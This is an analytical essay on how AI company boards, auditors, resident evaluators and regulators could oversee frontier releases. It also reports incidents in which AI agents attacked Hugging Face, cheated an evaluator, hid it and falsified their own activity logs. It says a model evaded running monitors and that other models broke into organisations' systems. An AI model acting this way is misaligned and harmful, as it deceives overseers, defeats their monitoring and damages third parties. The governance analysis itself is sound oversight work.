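### Reputation, reappointment and liability

Many directors care less about the money than about their reputation. This can work for or against safety, depending on whose opinion they value. Chief executives often influence who gets a seat on other boards, so a director known for blocking launches may receive fewer invitations. A safety researcher such as Paul Christiano cares about the opinion of his colleagues, who would notice if he approved a reckless release because he has published his estimates of the danger.

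A director's votes can affect his reputation only if people know about them. Most board decisions are secret, and nobody sees a disaster that a director prevented. But a director who wrongly blocks a launch can expect immediate complaints from staff and investors. For reputation to encourage caution, people who understand AI risk would have to see the evidence the board had, how each director voted and why. The company could publish this after a delay, with the dangerous technical details removed.

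Reappointment is a stronger incentive, because one person or group controls it. Coles and colleagues' results are consistent with directors going easy on a chief executive who helped to choose them. If executives influence reappointments, they can use that influence against a director who causes trouble, and they will always know who does. An outside body that wanted to reward careful directors would need much more information, including what each director read, asked and missed. Anthropic's trustees could in principle reward the directors they elect on this basis, since they have a right to request information.

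A company without such a body could give its safety directors one long, non-renewable term, perhaps six years, and allow their removal only for serious misconduct. That would protect directors who refuse to approve a launch, but also lazy ones. It also works only if someone other than the chief executive appoints the directors.

Personal liability should be a powerful incentive, since the directors in Rose's experiment focused heavily on legal defensibility, but at present it is weak because charter clauses excuse carelessness and insurers pay many of the settlements. Making directors pay for every bad outcome would go too far, because it would scare off qualified people, as the threat of damages did in the 1980s. Those who stayed might spend their time building a defensible record instead of asking awkward questions.

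A narrow rule would be more useful. Directors who knowingly approve a model's release before the company has completed a legally required safety test could owe a personal penalty that neither the company nor an insurer may pay. A regulator could enforce that without deciding whether the model was too dangerous or waiting for it to hurt anyone. It would need to see the test records and the board's minutes soon after the vote. Shareholders cannot do this because they usually see such documents only after the company has lost money.

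## Outside scrutiny: audits, resident evaluators and published decisions

Unless outsiders can see a model's test records, regulators cannot punish directors for approving it untested, and other AI researchers cannot think less of them for doing so. At most AI developers, only insiders see those records. In the autumn of 2026, companies and governments announced several schemes to give outsiders access. The schemes differ in who picks the outsiders, what they can see, who receives their findings, and what happens when they find a serious problem.

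### How an outsider could change a director's vote

The simplest benefit of outside scrutiny is that it gives directors information executives have not filtered. Blue Bell's executives told the board some good news about food safety and left out the bad. An outside inspector with a right to address the directors could have told them about the listeria tests.

An outsider's report also creates a record. A shareholder who sues under the duty to monitor has to show that directors consciously disregarded a problem, which is much easier if an evaluator described that problem in the board papers. Delaware still lets shareholders inspect such papers. If the report is public, directors who voted to launch anyway may also have to explain their votes to people whose opinions they value.

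Outside scrutiny works only if the people doing it have access to the evidence, the skill to understand it, and an income that does not depend on pleasing the company. Somebody with power also has to act on their findings.

Even a perfect audit would not stop every release that is bad for the public. In the earlier example of the $10 billion release, an auditor who showed that the risk of disaster was 3% rather than 1% would give loyal directors a reason to refuse. But if the auditor confirmed the 1%, they could still go ahead, whatever the expected loss to society, because correcting mistakes about the risk doesn't change whose losses the directors have to count. An audit should therefore prevent more of these releases at OpenAI, whose directors must put the mission first on safety, than at an ordinary corporation.

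### What 12 companies had promised by 2025

Many frontier developers publish a safety framework, which sets out how they will assess and respond to catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues graded 12 of these frameworks for the organisation SaferAI, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the whole process. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the Canadian developer Cohere scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

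The governance criteria cover who makes decisions and who can challenge them, whether the company is audited, what its board does, and how open it is about risk. Anthropic again scored highest, at 49%. Meta scored 15% and Google DeepMind 12%.

Stelling and colleagues counted board-level risk committees at only three of 12 companies. OpenAI scored 90% because its safety committee can demand information from executives and its board can reverse their decisions. Naver, a South Korean internet company, also scored 90% because its board or risk committee makes the final decision. Anthropic scored 25%. Its board approved the safety policy and received reports under it, but the framework named no risk committee, so including Anthropic in the count is generous. The other nine companies scored 10% or less.

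More companies promised external audits, but often narrow ones. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, promised annual audits and scored 90%. Anthropic scored 75% for roughly annual outside reviews, which it limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer on those terms can report that staff skipped a required step, but not that they followed every step and reached the wrong conclusion. All 12 companies scored zero on one criterion, a promise to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

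Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that these grades measure documents, not conduct. The grades also depend on the graders' judgment and reward the presence of a commitment more than its quality. OpenAI's 90% fairly describes its committee's powers, but nobody could tell from it whether the committee would hear about a server crash in July 2026.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, and its board now has a safety and risk committee, so the 25% grade is out of date. OpenAI's grade still applies to its Preparedness Framework, which was last updated in April 2025, but OpenAI has since published a second document. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies on 33 indicators that cover more than their frameworks.

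A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54% overall and 75% for governance, compared with a median governance score of 20%. These may be the most useful figures for a board, since most boards could improve a good deal by copying what competitors already do.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Donald Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised four layers of checks, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes. Each company would monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team would make sure that the monitoring worked. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" would also assess whether the monitoring worked. An independent board committee would receive reports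 from all of them and see that the company fixed any problems.

The promised board committee is less of a change for OpenAI and Anthropic, which already have one, than for some other signatories. The frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta, Nvidia and xAI were among the nine that scored 10% or less for board oversight in 2025. At SpaceX, which now owns xAI, Elon Musk would in effect choose the committee's members.

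The accord has no legal force, so a director who ignores it breaks no law. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". A company that falsely claimed to have completed its audit could still face claims from investors or customers it had misled.

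The accord also leaves its most important terms undefined. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits. One could hire the firm that designed its safeguards, agree on a narrow scope and publish a favourable report. Desai's company would probably gain from stricter rules on who qualifies, but she is right about the text. Business Standard also notes in *US AI accord* that the accord sets no common auditor or testing method.

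The signatories are supposed to fill these gaps by meeting regularly to agree on standards, so the companies being audited will write the standards. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

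Under the accord, auditors are asked whether controls are "operating as intended". This makes superficial audits easy, because a control can work as intended and still be inadequate. A good auditor should notice that OpenAI's monitors were not running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. But GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade monitors that were running, and an auditor who checked only whether they were switched on would have passed those monitors.

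On December 3, two months after the signing, the companies agreed with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Nobody can judge the audits until the companies name the auditors and publish the scope of the audits.

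### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

Anthropic and OpenAI had already made a more ambitious promise in September 2026, when Dario Amodei and Sam Altman committed their companies to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, as Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues recount in *Who Can Say No?* (2026).

In October, Anthropic began hosting evaluators from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question without revealing what was removed.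 This is an improvement on 2025, when no company's framework promised not to interfere with outside findings.

Other evaluators get less access than METR. Anthropic plans three tiers, and only METR has the third. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the first. It is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish.

A syndicated report carried by NDTV describes no comparable arrangement at OpenAI. It says both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of exposing trade secrets. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also cites the danger that some information could help malicious actors. These are good reasons to withhold details from the public, but not from the company's directors, who have to keep confidences anyway. METR could give the unredacted report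 directly to the board's safety and risk committee and to the trustees who elect most of the board. Neither member of that committee is an AI researcher, so the report would be one of the most useful documents they received.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. John Strand, who owns another security company, called the announcement the best news he had seen all week.

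A rough calculation supports Krell. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Reading them all at five minutes each would take 11,750 hours, more hours than six people work in a year. Sampling would not help much with events this rare. If each incident had appeared in only one transcript, a random sample of 10,000 would have had about a one in four chance of including at least one. The evaluators therefore have to rely on automated searches, which they should be able to design themselves, and on staff who tell them where to look. METR had asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, which may help evaluators more than six extra readers would.

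Rosenbacke and colleagues make a more basic objection. Anthropic compares its evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank does not decide whether its supervisor gets paid. A supervisor can also escalate from a question to a warning to an order, and can even freeze a product or block a dividend, while an evaluator can only publish. Anthropic also chose METR, and NDTV reports that experts worry about the companies picking their own reviewers. Anthropic responds that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. That removes one temptation, but an evaluator who wants to keep unusually good access still has a reason to soften its criticism.

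### Audits and board duties in law

Several US states have new AI safety laws that require developers to publish safety plans and report critical incidents. Crowell & Moring single out Illinois's SB 315 for requiring safety audits. Directors who skip an audit under the White House accord break a promise, but if a statute requires the audit, knowingly skipping it breaches their duty of loyalty, regardless of the size of the fine.

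California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a process for validating auditors, which could answer part of Desai's complaint. The state can check whether an auditor is competent, but even a competent auditor may be lenient to keep a client.

Suppose an audit firm earns $5 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the account for ten years. If an honest but harsh report would make losing the client 30 percentage points more likely, it would cost the firm $15 million in expected fees. Directors also have a motive to prefer a lenient firm. A reassuring report from a respectable firm helps the launch, and it helps the directors' defence if something goes wrong, because section 141(e) of the Delaware Code covers good-faith reliance on outside experts. A rule that let a regulator assign the auditor, or at least made the auditor hard to dismiss, would weaken both incentives.

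California's earlier law on frontier AI lets the state fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework. Stelling and colleagues point out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. Anthropic took in $1 million about every 12 minutes in the first nine months of 2026, so the legal obligation matters more to directors than the amount of the fine.

The European Union deals with boards more directly. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice and giving their safety framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code's safety and security chapter, a company must make its board or another suitable independent body responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. A board can give this job to a specific committee, such as its risk or audit committee. The company must also give those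 responsible enough staff, money and information.

That last requirement would have helped OpenAI's directors in 2023. But the code allows boards to use the audit committee, which Leo Strine warned against, and it does not change whom directors serve.

The table compares the main arrangements that companies have accepted.

| Scheme | Who chooses the outsider | What the outsider sees | Who hears the findings | What can follow |
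|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The company | Whatever the company and the auditor agree | A committee of the board | The committee should see that problems are fixed, but there is no penalty |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see | The public, with some redactions | Public criticism |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Anthropic, and the public if Anthropic approves | Anthropic may revise its report |
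| EU code of practice | The law, which gives the job to the AI Office | The company's framework and its reports on models | The AI Office | Fines under the AI Act |

None of these outsiders works for the board. The accord's auditor comes closest because it reports to a committee of directors, but the accord does not specify whether executives may edit the report first.

US investors may also learn more about what boards do. In 2025 an advisory committee recommended that the Securities and Exchange Commission require listed companies to disclose how their boards oversee the use of AI. A company could satisfy such a rule with general statements, but it would be harder to fake a count of how often the relevant board committee met and how often it asked for more tests.

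### What investigators found after the Hugging Face attack

Several outsiders examined OpenAI's largest failure of 2026, its agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR published an investigation in August and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. A scientific panel set up by the UN General Assembly published its own account in September. According to a summary by Rosenbacke and colleagues, the panel reported that the agents had also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. The panel warned that stopping this incident gave no assurance that people could keep control of more capable systems.

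The panel found that OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic in May but did not grasp its significance until an audit in July. A resident evaluator with the same access might also have missed its significance, unless they had been looking for coordination between agents or had known enough to recognise it. The panel also found that the agents had falsified their own activity logs, so an auditor needs records that the models under test cannot edit.

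OpenAI said its safety committee would oversee the investigation. The public does not know what the outside investigators told the committee, or whether its members could question them without executives in the room. The outside reports also came far too late to inform the most important decision, whether to restart the cybersecurity tests, which OpenAI did three days after the July 4 crash.

An annual audit cannot influence a decision that takes three days, and even a quarterly one may miss a whole model. OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and held back a successor on September 28. Desai praises a new joint offering from the AICPA, a professional body for accountants, and AIUC, a start-up that certifies AI agents, but its retests happen every three months. Resident evaluators can react faster if they know whom to call and that person can stop the test.

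### Binding decisions from outside the company

Two members of Meta's Oversight Board, Yoshino and Lemos, think AI companies should give outsiders the final say on some questions. Meta set up the board to review its decisions on users' posts, and it must obey the board's orders to restore or remove a post. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (2026) proposes similar bodies to judge whether AI developers are living up to their stated values.

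The design is meant to prevent a company from getting rid of awkward overseers. The company would give the body money that it could not take back. Members would serve fixed, staggered terms, and nobody could remove them without cause. They would come from many parts of the world and publish reasons for their decisions. The company would have to obey binding decisions and respond publicly to the rest. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, serve one-year terms. Yoshino and Lemos also criticise the trust's "near-total opacity", though Anthropic has since disclosed more about the trust's powers in its prospectus.

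They cite the Oversight Board's record as evidence. The Board has issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, and by its own count Meta has adopted about three quarters of the recommendations in whole or in part. This shows that a large technology company can accept an outside body whose decisions on particular cases it cannot overrule. But it is weak evidence about AI releases, because restoring one post costs Meta almost nothing, while delaying a frontier model could cost billions. Meta can also ignore the recommendations, which are the part of the Board's work that might affect its business, and adopting one "in part" can mean very little.

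Timing is also a problem. A company can restore a post months later with little lost, but it cannot recall a model that criminals have copied, so an outside body for AI would have to decide before release. It would need technical staff to do this. The caseload should be manageable, since a developer makes only a few major releases a year and the Oversight Board has averaged about 30 decisions a year since its launch.

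Unlike an audit, an outside body with a veto could block a release because of losses to people other than shareholders. That makes it the most promising of these ideas for the $10 billion release, but also the one a company is least likely to accept. Directors would have to give up control over their most valuable decision, and investors would ask why. Directors might agree under pressure from a government, as OpenAI did with the attorneys general, or after a disaster.

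### A public record of who can stop what

Rosenbacke and colleagues (October 2026) suggest a first step that a developer could take next week without anyone's permission. The developer would publish a map showing who can stop a training run, a release or a running agent, and who can overrule that person. It would also keep a register of important decisions.

Staff would record each decision before the company acts on it. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the company could still reverse the decision. Someone would add the outcome later. An independent supervisor would read the full records. The public would see a summary that names the person who decided but not those who objected, so that junior staff could object safely. A register would also list each AI agent with its owner, purpose and expiry date.

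Such a register would fill the largest gap in the public account of OpenAI's year. OpenAI attributed most of its important decisions in 2026 to "we" or did not say who made them. A register would show who let the July tests restart and whether anyone objected. It would also cover the small decisions before a release, such as which incidents staff class as minor.

The proposal usefully requires each answer to contain a name, a date, a number that somebody else can check, and a stop that the company has used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. OpenAI could already partly answer by explaining the two delays its safety committee requested.

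The map and register would not stop anything themselves, so the second step is a contract that gives resident supervisors the power to halt a short list of actions, such as releasing a model above a stated level of ability or letting agents work outside a test environment. Participating developers would pay into a common fund, so none would pay its own supervisors. The supervisors would take a concern to a named executive, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a deadline at each stage. The board would therefore hear about a serious dispute even if the chief executive did not want it to. The third step is legislation, because a company could withdraw from a contract just when the supervisors wanted to stop something valuable.

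Developers would also publish how long each model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. If a company finishes a model every three months and its only review team needs five months for each, after a year it has four models and one completed review. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this backlog "review debt". They admit that no particular ratio of build time to review time is safe and that a long review can still be a bad one, so they want each company to state in advance what it must finish checking before it takes the next step.

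Nobody has tried the proposal at a frontier developer. Three of the four people who wrote it work on tools for reviewing decisions. Their main historical evidence is a list of 50 older safeguards, from football referees to bank supervisors, almost all of which began as a single rule. But the list includes only famous safeguards, so it leaves out single rules that never developed further.

They acknowledge that attackers or lobbyists could use a map of who can stop a model to decide whom to pressure. They also acknowledge that supervisors would depend on the developer for information, and that many would have worked for a developer or hope to. Supervisors can also fail to use their powers. Switzerland's financial regulator had wide powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used its strongest powers before the bank collapsed in 2023.

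Company lawyers are likely to raise a different objection, that a register showing a director read a written warning and overruled it is close to ideal evidence for a shareholder who has to prove conscious disregard. This gives the public a reason to want a register, but it also gives directors a reason to keep the entries vague or to settle the real question before anyone opens it. Directors might also choose whatever is easiest to defend, as those in Rose's experiment sometimes did. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have reviewers judge how the person decided rather than how the decision turned out, so that a reasonable bet that failed would not ruin anyone. The business judgment rule already treats directors in much the same way, which should reassure some of the lawyers.

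A developer could try the idea on a past decision with little effort. For example, OpenAI could publish who restarted the cybersecurity tests on July 7, what that person knew about the crash three days earlier, and whether anyone on the safety committee had heard of it.
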